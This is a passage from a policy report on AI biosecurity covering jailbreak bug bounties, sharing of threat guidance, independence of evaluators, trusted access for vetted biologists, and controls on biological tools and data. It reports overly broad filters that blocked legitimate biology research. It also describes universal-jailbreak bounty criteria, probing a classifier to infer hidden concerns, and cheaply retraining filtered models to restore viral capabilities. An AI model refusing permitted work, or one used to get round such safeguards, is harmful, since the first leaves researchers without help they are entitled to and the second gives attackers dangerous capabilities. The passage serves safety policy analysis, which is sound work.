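| A version without refusals | What a user could get if every safeguard failed | How hard it is to make the safeguards fail |
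| Early access | Problems that the developer can still fix | The behaviour of a version that changes later |
| Transcripts of test runs | Why the model succeeded or failed | What real users do |
| Records of real use | Whether safeguards work in practice | Misuse on services that store nothing |

### OpenAI's biology bug bounty

OpenAI also offers outsiders a bug bounty, which is a reward for reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it. Its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a "universal jailbreak", a single prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer all ten of the company's test questions. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts could earn $10,000.

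The next version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), cut the number of questions to five. To count as a full finding, one prompt had to produce answers to all five in a new chat without triggering the company's moderation. In July, OpenAI made the scheme a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000, according to *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). OpenAI can choose to pay a smaller reward for a partial success.

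OpenAI invites specialists it already trusts to the contest and considers applications from others, who give their name, affiliation and experience. Participants must have a ChatGPT account and sign a non-disclosure agreement. These restrictions are sensible, because an open contest would invite strangers to practise getting dangerous answers, and it would be hard to tell which of them intended harm.

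The bounty has one advantage over a commissioned evaluation: participants earn money only by finding flaws. But it measures a narrow kind of failure, in which one prompt works on all five questions. A plotter who needs help with only one step doesn't need such a prompt, so a weakness that earns a participant little could still matter a great deal.

The secrecy terms for GPT-5.5 covered participants' prompts, findings and communications with OpenAI, as well as the model's answers. Keeping the prompts and answers secret protects the public, but extending secrecy to every finding and message mostly protects the company, because a participant who thinks OpenAI has ignored a serious weakness cannot say so in public. In ordinary computer security, researchers often give a company a fixed period, such as 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it. Publishing a working jailbreak would be irresponsible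 even after 90 days, but OpenAI could let participants report an unrepaired one to CAISI or the UK institute.

It could also publish how many people took part, how many hours they spent and how many succeeded. If nobody wins, the safeguards may be strong, or few people may have tried. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and cites internal and external testing followed by repairs. Outsiders can't tell how much the bounty contributed.

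### Passing threat information to developers

A developer's classifier can only screen for what its designers have thought of. If they don't know which routes to a weapon specialists worry about, they may block thousands of harmless questions and miss a dangerous one that sounds ordinary. This is the stronger half of the Commission's argument, because governments have given developers much less than developers have given them, at least in public.

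The obvious obstacle to sharing knowledge with governments is that some of it is classified. A company could employ people with security clearances, but vetting takes time, and the United States generally grants clearances only to its own citizens, while many AI researchers are citizens of other countries. Cleared employees also may not share secrets with uncleared colleagues, so the few employees who know what to look for might be unable to tell the people building the classifier.

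Work on nuclear weapons provides a precedent for getting round this. In 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy, written so that the company's technical staff could use it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. In early tests on artificial conversations, the classifier caught about 95% of the worrying ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

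A similar list for biology would probably flag many more innocent people, because far more people have good reasons to ask about viruses than about enriching uranium. It could still help if officials based it on combinations of behaviour rather than single topics.

Officials could also run their secret questions themselves and give the developer only a grade. This protects the questions, but a developer that learns only that its model failed in virology may not know what to fix. As a compromise, officials could write new questions that test the same weakness without revealing the original concern.

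Leaks are more dangerous in biology than the Commission's comparison with cybersecurity implies. When a warning about a computer attack leaks, companies can update their software, and the warning soon loses its value to attackers. Nobody can update the human immune system in the same way, so a leaked description of a dangerous method could stay useful for decades. A developer that receives such information should keep it out of the model's training data, because a user might later get the model to reveal it.

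Even a separate classifier could reveal part of the secret. A patient user might work out what the government fears by asking many slightly different questions and noting which ones the classifier blocks. Blocking a wider range of questions than the secret requires would make this harder, but it would also block some questions from honest researchers.

Giving outside evaluators access to a model creates a similar risk. An attacker would want a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, so each additional evaluator who can use one is another person through whom access could leak. Evaluators can usually run their tests on the developer's servers without holding a copy of the model, which limits the damage if someone steals a password.

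### A company's influence over its evaluators

A company that gives outside evaluators access to a model decides which version they see, for how long and with which protections switched off, and it can withdraw that access. An evaluator that hopes to test the company's next model therefore has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one, even if nobody asks it to.

SecureBio published GPT-5.6 Sol's poor refusal score as well as GPT-5.5's impressive results, which is reassuring on this point. But OpenAI still controls the timetable when evaluators get a week's access that ends before the public release. Companies could reduce their influence by agreeing with evaluators on the dates, the versions and the right to publish before anyone knows the results.

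Commercial ties can be less visible. Scale AI built the government's chemistry test and also provides services to AI developers. Meta, which makes its own AI models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. These ties are a good reason for the government to check the questions and scores itself, though they don't mean the test is biased. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

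The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that government-funded research centres assess AI developers without taking money from them. The proposal concerns hacking, but Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore are such centres and already employ biologists. Both work with OpenAI, and Livermore uses OpenAI's models for research on medical countermeasures, so they are not completely independent. But neither depends on the company to survive, as a small non-profit or start-up might.

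Governments can put pressure on evaluators too. CAISSI staff have recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that officials will alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry, while others hope that it will gain influence and money. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Unless it starts publishing them again, outsiders won't be able to tell whether its findings have changed.

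### Whether governments can use what they receive

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also acting as the centre's director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

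Funding could get even tighter. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that the administration's proposed cuts to NIST and the centre threaten the expertise its own AI plans depend on. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This suggests that OpenAI wants more than a weak evaluator, although a friendly federal tester might also suit it better than a dozen strict state ones.

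There are also few officials who would act on a worrying result. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of President Biden's term, and describes an effort to restore some of that expertise after deep cuts. The White House pandemic office had 15 employees in 2024 and two in 2026, according to SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). If CAISI found a dangerous biological ability in a model a week before its release, two people could do little to prepare hospitals and laboratories for it.

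The US government has put more effort into testing models' hacking abilities. An executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests and asks participating developers to give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company receives them. The framework is voluntary (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). The White House finalised it in August but had still not published it a month later, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

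Early testing in biology still depends on agreements that either side can abandon. Thirty days would be a clear improvement on the week SecureBio had, but only if the government employed enough biologists to use the time. The Commission is right that agencies need access to commercial models. But the centre has done more than 40 evaluations, so its shortage of money and staff looks like a bigger obstacle than a lack of models to test.

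Governments already employ many scientists who study dangerous pathogens, and having a few of them write threat guidance that developers without clearances could use would cost relatively little. The nuclear list shows that officials can do this when they choose to. A biological version could begin with two or three well-understood threats, and officials could use their own secret questions to test the classifiers developers build from it before adding more.

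## Giving vetted defenders access to general AI models

Better threat guidance would help a developer's classifier recognise dangerous requests, but the classifier would still block some people who defend against disease, because a would-be attacker might ask about the same things. Anyone who makes a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen they want to stop. A laboratory designing a diagnostic test has to know which parts of a virus distinguish it from related viruses, and a company that screens DNA orders has to know what makes a sequence dangerous.

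### Why better filters are not enough

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter so broad that it sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that refining the filter first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August the company retrained the filter on more detailed rules, and the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests.

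That improvement mostly helped patients, students and doctors, who can now ask Fable what a blood test means. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still go to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic admitted that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

However much developers improve the filter, it cannot show what a user intends. Trusted access therefore adds information about the user, such as their employer and who supervises their work. Similarly, a pharmacist supplies morphine to a hospital but not to a stranger.

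Without special access for vetted defenders, filters could hinder defenders more than attackers. Attackers can lie about their purpose or buy resold accounts, but a public-health laboratory that follows the rules has to use the weaker model. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, and says it has chosen to put safety first in dual-use cases.

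### What an applicant has to show

A hospital laboratory that wants help designing a quick test for a mosquito-borne virus can apply for fewer restrictions on OpenAI's main models through the form in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. It must prove its identity and show that the applicant works there and has the authority to apply. Its purpose must also fit its mission, which should be easy to show for a hospital that wants a diagnostic test but harder for a furniture company that wants to study virology.

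OpenAI then asks how the laboratory controls its own staff. The laboratory must confirm that it has a misconduct policy and a way to report misconduct, regularly reviews who has access, divides sensitive duties among several people, and checks backgrounds where appropriate. It must also name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee how staff use the model. Applicants confirm all this by ticking boxes, which is weak evidence, although OpenAI can ask for documents before approval or at any time afterwards.

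OpenAI's special access programme also takes account of biosafety. It is for institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and they apply through their OpenAI account representative.

If OpenAI approves the hospital laboratory, the laboratory's staff may use the models only for the work described in the application. The permitted categories are broad and include vaccines, diagnostics, public-health work and supervised teaching. The laboratory must tell OpenAI if its plans change materially.

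The rules for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised model for the life sciences, are stricter about individual users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, one laboratory's approval does not extend to another department just because both use the same university's email addresses. In large organisations, administrators should turn on the model only for approved members.

Under the special access programme, models give approved users more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still block help with weapons, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse. Customers with trusted access to the main models must report any suspected misuse or break-in within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend their access without a refund, at its "sole discretion". If someone uses a customer's login in breach of the terms and a third party sues OpenAI, the customer must cover the cost. A large drug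 company can bear that risk more easily than a laboratory with 12 staff.

### OpenAI's separate routes

OpenAI has opened several routes since it began offering trusted access, and they differ in who can apply and what they receive.

| Route | Who can apply | What they receive | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access to main models | Vetted organisations that do biology research | OpenAI's ordinary models with fewer biology restrictions | Only the work in the approved application |
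| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | A specialised model, in two tiers | Internal use by approved staff |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind | No use through an API, the connection that lets other software call the model |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Teams building defensive tools, anywhere in the world | Free API use of GPT-Rosalind and launch support | Clear public benefit, with priority for work that others can use |
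| Government trusted access | Selected US and allied government partners | GPT-Rosalind for approved missions | Authorised users and expert review of results |

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026, at first only to approved business customers in the United States. The model can search scientific databases, analyse genetic data and plan experiments. OpenAI made it available to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September and began charging its published prices on 5 October, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Ten days later, OpenAI announced the plan for American universities in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*.

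The model's two tiers are called Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday tasks such as reading papers, writing scientific code and planning experiments. Research is for more advanced work and includes the newest version, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation with Discovery access must pass a further review to use the Research models.

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense on 29 May. Applicants explain what problem they want to solve, why AI would help, what success would look like and how they will share the results. The company opened GPT-Rosalind to selected government partners the same day. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* that OpenAI had briefed the White House and several federal agencies beforehand. He also notes that President Trump had just postponed an order creating a government review of powerful models, so OpenAI was setting its own terms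 for early government access.

In a footnote to its June biodefence plan, OpenAI excludes "dangerous gain-of-function research" as defined in a 2025 executive order, or in any US framework that replaces it. The order covers work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful or more transmissible and could have serious consequences for society. OpenAI's exclusion also covers planning and troubleshooting such work, so it would probably have ruled out the chikungunya grant application that Anthropic's classifier blocked. The exclusion applies to laboratories in Oslo or Nairobi too, even though it relies on an American definition that a future US government could change.

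### What the first partners planned to do

OpenAI named four organisations that planned to use GPT-Rosalind for biodefence. One of them, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, makes software that checks DNA orders by predicting what a sequence does. Wittmann and colleagues expect DNA makers to need this kind of check as design software improves. Fourth Eon wanted to test GPT-Rosalind in a system that analyses sequences and writes detailed threat assessments.

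OpenAI's general rules may be an obstacle, because they allow organisations to use GPT-Rosalind in internal tools but not in products for outside customers. Fourth Eon could use the model to develop its software, but it could not sell DNA makers a product that sends each order to the model. OpenAI may have agreed different terms with the developers it sponsors. If it hasn't, the rules conflict with the programme's purpose, because screening software protects people only if DNA makers use it.

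Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was examining whether the model could help its scientists choose better candidates for medical countermeasures and connect computer designs with simulations and laboratory results. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to add the model to a system that screens altered enzymes for use in treatments, countermeasures and the study of new threats.

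CEPI, the vaccine funder, received access for its work to produce vaccines within 100 days, including for the Ebola outbreak then in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Buntz notes that the outbreak involved the Bundibugyo strain, which has no licensed vaccine, and that the World Health Organization had declared it an emergency on 17 May.

These were plans. OpenAI updated its launch page in September to announce wider availability and prices, but it reported no results from the four partners. Six months is a short time in vaccine research, but screening software is quicker to test. Fourth Eon could run the same sequences through its system with and without GPT-Rosalind, then count how many dangerous sequences each version catches and how many harmless ones it flags.

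### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic sells the same model under two names. The public can use Claude Fable 5.1, while vetted users can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for their field. Biologists apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September 2026, reported that the company had enrolled the first participants. At the time, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic wanted to add more American and foreign partners as quickly as possible.

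Other biologists have to use the weaker Opus models for professional research. In August Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, and credits of up to $50,000 per project for those who need more. These offers reduce the cost of using Claude but do not relax its biology safeguards. However, for a grant programme on rare diseases, Anthropic said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions.

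The US government's involvement in Anthropic's programme could help reveal applicants' links to weapons programmes. But it could also give officials influence over which foreign scientists get the best models, and they might refuse some scientists because of a trade dispute unrelated to biology.

Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced a comparable way for vetted biologists to use its general Gemini models with looser safeguards. In 2025 Google gave selected research organisations early access to its AI co-scientist, a research assistant built on Gemini, through a "trusted tester" programme, but it did not present this as a way to relax the biology safeguards on its other models.

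On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Vetted biologists keep the models they already have. Other biologists lose little in the short term, because Fable was already sending their professional questions to Opus.

It is less clear whether vetted biologists will get the next model before the public does. There is a good case for letting them, since trusted access relies partly on knowing the user and so depends less on the filters that Anthropic wants to improve. Early access would give defenders a head start over anyone waiting for the public version. But a new model might be dangerous enough that Anthropic would want better filters even for vetted users.

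### Whether access has helped defenders so far

OpenAI argues that advanced AI should give defenders a meaningful advantage before less responsible people can use similar capabilities for harm. The idea is sensible, but there is little direct evidence yet that trusted access has given defenders this advantage.

The most relevant laboratory results come from Anthropic, which gave Mythos 5.1 freely available protein-design software and asked it to design proteins that attach to 12 targets. Attaching to a target is the first step for many medicines. Two outside organisations tested the designs, and nearly half worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%.

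One target was a protein from Nipah virus, which kills roughly 40–75% of the people it infects. Anthropic reported that for this target and two others, Claude's designs attached ten times more strongly than the best entries in a public competition. The exception, given in a footnote, was a Nipah entry that attached to a different part of the protein about as strongly as Claude's best design. None of these results shows that a design would be a safe or effective treatment.

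OpenAI's early results for GPT-Rosalind came mostly from tests on a computer. In one test, the model beat the general GPT-5.4 model on six of 11 research tasks. In another, run with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, it predicted how unpublished RNA sequences would behave. The best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts.

This method can make a model look much better than it would be in ordinary use. A model with a one in five chance of beating a given score on each independent attempt would beat it at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. A scientist who receives ten answers may not know which is best until she has tested them all.

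In February, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that an automated laboratory run by GPT-5 had cut the cost of one way of making proteins by about 40%. Cheaper proteins could help people who develop tests and treatments. But Buntz points out that the figure measures the whole system, including the robots and the people who prepared the samples, more than it measures the model.

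The newest evidence is about ordinary medicines. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes the company's work with six drug-development partners and says it will have to improve Claude further. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* noted in April that no drug discovered or designed entirely by AI had passed phase 3, the large late-stage trials.

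A chatbot cannot do the steps that take up most of the time in making a vaccine. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists in China published the virus's genome. US regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. A better model could have saved at most two days at the design stage. It might have saved more by helping to plan trials or prepare documents for regulators. It could also help more with a disease for which nobody knows how to design a good vaccine.

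Defenders also need staff and hospitals. According to Buntz, the US budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut $356 million from ASPR and end a programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies, although it would spare work on medical countermeasures. Free access to GPT-Rosalind would not make up for these cuts if Congress approves them.

Trusted access gives defenders an advantage only while attackers cannot get similar help elsewhere, and OpenAI expects these capabilities to keep spreading. Once a freely downloadable model can do the same work, attackers will not need an approved account, and defenders will benefit from their head start only if they have used it to build defences. This is a good reason to favour projects such as better DNA screening, which will keep protecting people after the model behind it is out of date.

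In its biodefence plan, OpenAI promises to measure defensive benefits as well as risks, and to test its tools in preparedness exercises. A good test would randomly divide experienced outbreak teams into two groups and give both the same simulated epidemic. One group would use GPT-Rosalind and the other the best public model. Researchers could then compare how long each group took to identify the pathogen and how many mistakes it made. Comparing GPT-Rosalind with no AI would exaggerate the value of trusted access, because defenders can already use public models.

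### Insiders, stolen accounts and mixed laboratories

Vetting an institution does not show that everyone who works there is trustworthy. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and some scientists still doubt the conclusion. Ivins was a senior scientist at a respected laboratory and had worked on vaccines for years, so he would probably have passed any check of his employer and purpose.

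Limiting the number of users reduces this risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 organisations each have 40 approved users, and that one user in 10,000 misuses the model or loses control of an account each year. There would be two serious incidents a year. If each organisation approved only ten people, there would be one every two years. This is why it matters that approval for one laboratory does not cover the whole university.

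A stolen account is especially dangerous if it lets the thief bypass the ordinary filters. OpenAI requires notice of a theft within 24 hours, but this doesn't help much if nobody has noticed the theft, and a skilled thief may need less time. Approved accounts should therefore require a physical security key at login, and the developer should look for sudden changes in what a user asks about.

OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, even though Research users have the stronger models. This is partly reasonable because the company reviews Research applicants more thoroughly and their legitimate work would set off more alarms. But the additional review gives little protection against someone who steals a user's access or a dishonest employee who misuses it. It would be better to let Research users do more while watching at least as closely for behaviour that does not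 fit their approved project.

Some laboratories do both protective and risky work, sometimes with the same people. A vaccine team might want to predict which mutations could let a virus escape the current vaccine, so that it can prepare an update. Someone who wanted to make the virus more dangerous could use the same predictions. Making the mutated viruses could well count as dangerous gain-of-function research, but it is less clear whether OpenAI's exclusion covers computer predictions that nobody intends to test in a laboratory.

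A developer could handle such cases by approving each project separately, as hospital ethics committees do with trials. The vaccine team could use the model to design its vaccine straight away, while specialists looked more closely at the prediction work. This would take longer than approving the whole institution, but it would be easier to notice when someone moved from one kind of work to the other.

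### Who is left out

A virologist at a public laboratory in Uganda during the Ebola outbreak, for example, cannot use OpenAI's academic plan because it covers only US universities. Her laboratory could apply for GPT-Rosalind, but it would need an Enterprise or Business agreement and would have to pay. Under the arrangements Anthropic described in September, she could not use Mythos, but she could apply for a free subscription with access to Opus.

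Her best chance might be Rosalind Biodefense, which is free and open to applicants from any country, including small and medium-sized companies, universities and non-profits. But she would need a project that builds a defensive tool, and writing a detailed proposal during an outbreak may be hard. She may benefit indirectly through CEPI, though its priorities may differ from hers.

Small laboratories everywhere struggle to meet security requirements. In a team of four, the person who watches for insider threats may also have the most access to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the intended users as qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security and governance. Strong security and governance are reasonable requirements, but a poorly funded laboratory may lack them even if its staff are honest and its work is urgent.

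A national laboratory or a regional health agency could manage access for several small laboratories. It could check their staff, provide secure computers and employ one person to watch for misuse. OpenAI would have to change its rules to allow this, because it currently forbids approved organisations from giving outside users access to GPT-Rosalind.

Applicants whom OpenAI turns down have few options. OpenAI says in *Rosalind Biodefense Program* that it receives too many applications to give detailed feedback on those it does not approve, though applicants can revise and resubmit a proposal. In *Request access*, the form for the GPT-Rosalind research preview, OpenAI told organisations that they might be eligible later. It now tells GPT-Rosalind applicants to follow the instructions in their decision notice and to contact customer support if the next step is unclear. It does not describe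 an appeal to anyone outside the company.

OpenAI could safely tell rejected applicants whether the problem was their identity, their security or their project, though too much feedback could teach a dishonest applicant what to write next time. It could also let a biologist from outside the company review disputed refusals. If OpenAI published the number of applications it approves and rejects from each country, the figures would show whether the programme is in practice open to the whole world, as it is in principle.

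Axios quotes Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life-sciences products, as saying that the company restricts access to maximise use while reducing the risk of misuse. Anthropic argues that misuse of Fable in biology could be catastrophic, and says it is committed to giving researchers a safe way to use its best models. These are fair reasons to vet people carefully, but they don't justify preventing a laboratory from challenging a mistake.

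### Relying on one supplier

Defenders who build their work around one company's model may find it hard to switch to another. Suppose a health agency uses GPT-Rosalind to sort reports of unusual illness. To change models later, it would have to rewrite its software, retrain its staff and check that the new model does not miss outbreaks the old one would have found. Free access makes it easier to start using a model, but it does not reduce the work of switching.

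OpenAI wants the results of Rosalind Biodefense projects to be widely available, and gives priority to teams with a clear plan for sharing them. Sharing helps less when an openly licensed program relies on GPT-Rosalind, because people without access to the model can copy the program but cannot run it properly.

A government can also interrupt access to a model. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to restore access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export-control directive interrupted it. Following government approval on 26 June, the company restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations while still working with officials to expand access to other partners in the US and abroad. A foreign health ministry that relied on such a model during an epidemic could lose access because of a US government decision, even if neither the ministry nor the company had done anything wrong.

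OpenAI says in its biodefence plan that being able to narrow or revoke access is part of what allows it to share stronger capabilities. It also says that AI should strengthen existing disease-surveillance institutions, "not displace them". The company needs to be able to close a stolen account at once, but it has much less reason to withdraw a model suddenly because of a price change or a new product. In those cases, it could promise biodefence users several months' notice.

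Defenders can also protect themselves against losing access to a model. They can store their data in formats that other software can read, and keep a record of how people did each task before the model took it over. They should also run a second company's model on the same work every few months. Even if that model is slightly worse, a health agency would be much better off with it than with none in an emergency.

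## Controlling access to specialised biological AI tools and data

OpenAI can suspend a biologist's use of GPT-Rosalind because the model runs on the company's own servers. But anyone can download many other biological AI tools, such as models that design proteins. University researchers often build and publish these tools, and many are small enough to run on a laboratory's own computer. The developers can't monitor or suspend the use of a downloaded copy.

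Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards in only 1.4% of biological models that are not language models, compared with 95% of the leading language models. About 58% of all the models it examined came with open code for running them, and 46% came with their training data. Drug companies usually keep their tools and data private for commercial reasons, so Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes open tools and data, including those from universities, as the greater concern.

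### How the Nuclear Threat Initiative would sort the tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI, proposes managed access. This means controlling who can use a specialised tool or dataset, with checks that match its risk.

A developer first checks the tool against a list of ways people could misuse tools of its type. For protein design software, for example, the list includes making toxins more harmful. The developer then considers whether the model learned from new laboratory data, whether it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, and whether it works across many kinds of organism. Each of these can raise the risk level.

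| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or genomes, not validated by experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that it evades existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
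| 4, high | A model of high-risk pathogens, validated with new laboratory data on their variants | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, and users send it requests. The developer can watch for unusual use and keep any safeguards in place, so the framework allows lighter checks than for a download. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version on its website, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights.

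At level 2, the developer checks only for a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. At level 3, the developer also confirms the user's identity, perhaps with a video call or a government document, and looks for evidence of scientific work, such as publications. At level 4, it examines the project, including funding documents, and may contact a colleague who knows the plans. Under the licences, users may share a level 2 tool only with other legitimate users, and may not share a level 3 or 4 tool at all.

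Carter and Butchello give no formula for choosing a level. They would prefer biosecurity experts to help with each assessment, but recognise that many developers have no access to them. Two careful developers could therefore rate the same tool differently, and a developer who wants to publish openly has a reason to choose the lower level. Although the framework emphasises high-risk tools, it would also change current practice for the broad protein and genome models it places at level 2, which are often free for anyone to download.

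### Two imaginary tools

Suppose a university group builds Crumb, a model that predicts which enzymes will keep bread soft longer. The group trained it on public data about a few enzymes used in baking, and none of NTI's misuse scenarios seems to apply. Crumb belongs at level 1, so the group can put everything online under an ordinary open-source licence without screening users.

Another group builds Lookout, which predicts which mutations would let a dangerous respiratory virus escape current vaccines. The group trained Lookout on its own laboratory measurements of several hundred variants. Vaccine makers could use the predictions to prepare an update, but someone else could use them to choose a more dangerous variant. Lookout belongs at level 4 because it involves a high-risk pathogen and new laboratory data.

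If a vaccine company wanted its own copy of Lookout, it would have to identify its staff, describe its project and show who was funding it. If it only wanted to send questions to the group's server, it would need a good reason but not a documented project. The group could also publish Lookout's code while withholding the weights and the measurements. Other scientists could examine the method, but they could not rebuild the same model without the measurements.

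### Who pays for the checks

Crumb costs its makers almost nothing after release, while Lookout needs servers, legal advice and someone to check applicants. If 300 people applied each year and each application took three hours to check, the checks alone would take 900 hours a year, about half a full-time job. A research grant may run out long before people stop wanting to use the model.

Carter and Butchello want funders of these tools to offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow the access rules, and to pay for shared platforms where needed. A shared platform could check users for many tools, so a small laboratory would not need its own system. NTI plans to explore building one as a demonstration. The vaccine funder CEPI is designing managed access into its AI system for pandemic preparedness, along with a separate AI agent that could monitor for biosecurity risks.

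Whoever runs a platform must also be acceptable to its users. Some of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed thought foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government. Another said scientists might hesitate to give their names in case their research interests made them a target for funding cuts. AI companies could contribute computing power and their experience of vetting biologists, but a scientist might not want to give an unpublished model to a company that sells a competing one. It would be better for the companies to support a platform that somebody else controls.

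### Sorting biological data by risk

Restricting Lookout would achieve little if anyone could download its training data and build another. In February 2026, Doni Bloomfield of Fordham University and colleagues proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. A separate paper by some of the same researchers, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), describes what each level might contain.

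| Level | New data it would cover | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None required |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access with a record of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics, such as which species they infect | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses that infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use |
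| 4 | Variants of potentially pandemic viruses with enhanced harmful traits | Screening before access |

The rules would apply only to data that scientists have yet to produce. Yassif, a senior adviser to NTI's biology programme, thinks trying to remove existing data from the internet would probably fail and could harm public-health systems that rely on the data. She also points out that most of the data needed for future biological models does not exist yet.

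The restrictions would cover a small share of biological data, but level 1 is broad enough that it could include a plant scientist's sequence of a new tomato virus. Controls at that level would be light. They would become demanding only at levels 3 and 4, where researchers would work in a trusted research environment. A scientist would prove her identity, get her project approved, and send her analysis code to the secure computers that held the data. Staff would check her results before releasing them to her, and the data would stay on those computers.

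Health researchers in England already use a system of this kind, OpenSAFELY, to study patients' records. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing examples do not involve training large AI models, which needs far more computing power. They would also bar researchers from exporting the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. Other scientists could then use the model only through a hosted service, which someone would also have to pay for.

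An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would cover both privately and government-funded scientists. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues included the deadline and the right to appeal partly because committees that control human genetic data have sometimes taken months to answer requests, with little chance of appeal.

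### Whether leaving data out of training works

Some developers already choose to leave viral data out of training. Iraola Iribarren (2026) reports in *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens* that the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded viruses that infect people and other complex organisms, citing ethical and safety risks. Evo 2 then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. An open version of the protein model ESM3 also got worse at tasks involving viruses after its developer removed viral proteins from the training data.

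These comparisons don't show how much of the weakness came from the missing data or how long it would last. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) examined both questions directly in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They compared protein models of the same type at five sizes, trained with and without viral proteins.

Leaving out the viral proteins worked fairly well at first. The ordinary models became much better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins as they grew from the smallest size to the largest. The models trained without viral data improved only 36% as much (plausible range 13% to 60%). They improved 99% as much on other proteins, so the exclusion barely reduced their usefulness for ordinary biology.

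The loss varied widely between viruses. Most of it was in predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed. A developer that reported only the average loss could suggest that the exclusion had worked for viruses it had barely affected.

Later training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability. Even for the largest model, the computing cost less than $80. That figure excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, but most of the relevant protein data is public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI coding agents are making it possible for non-experts to restore abilities in this way. However, it considers the misuse risk of Evo 2 probably low, because other public models already outperform Evo 2.

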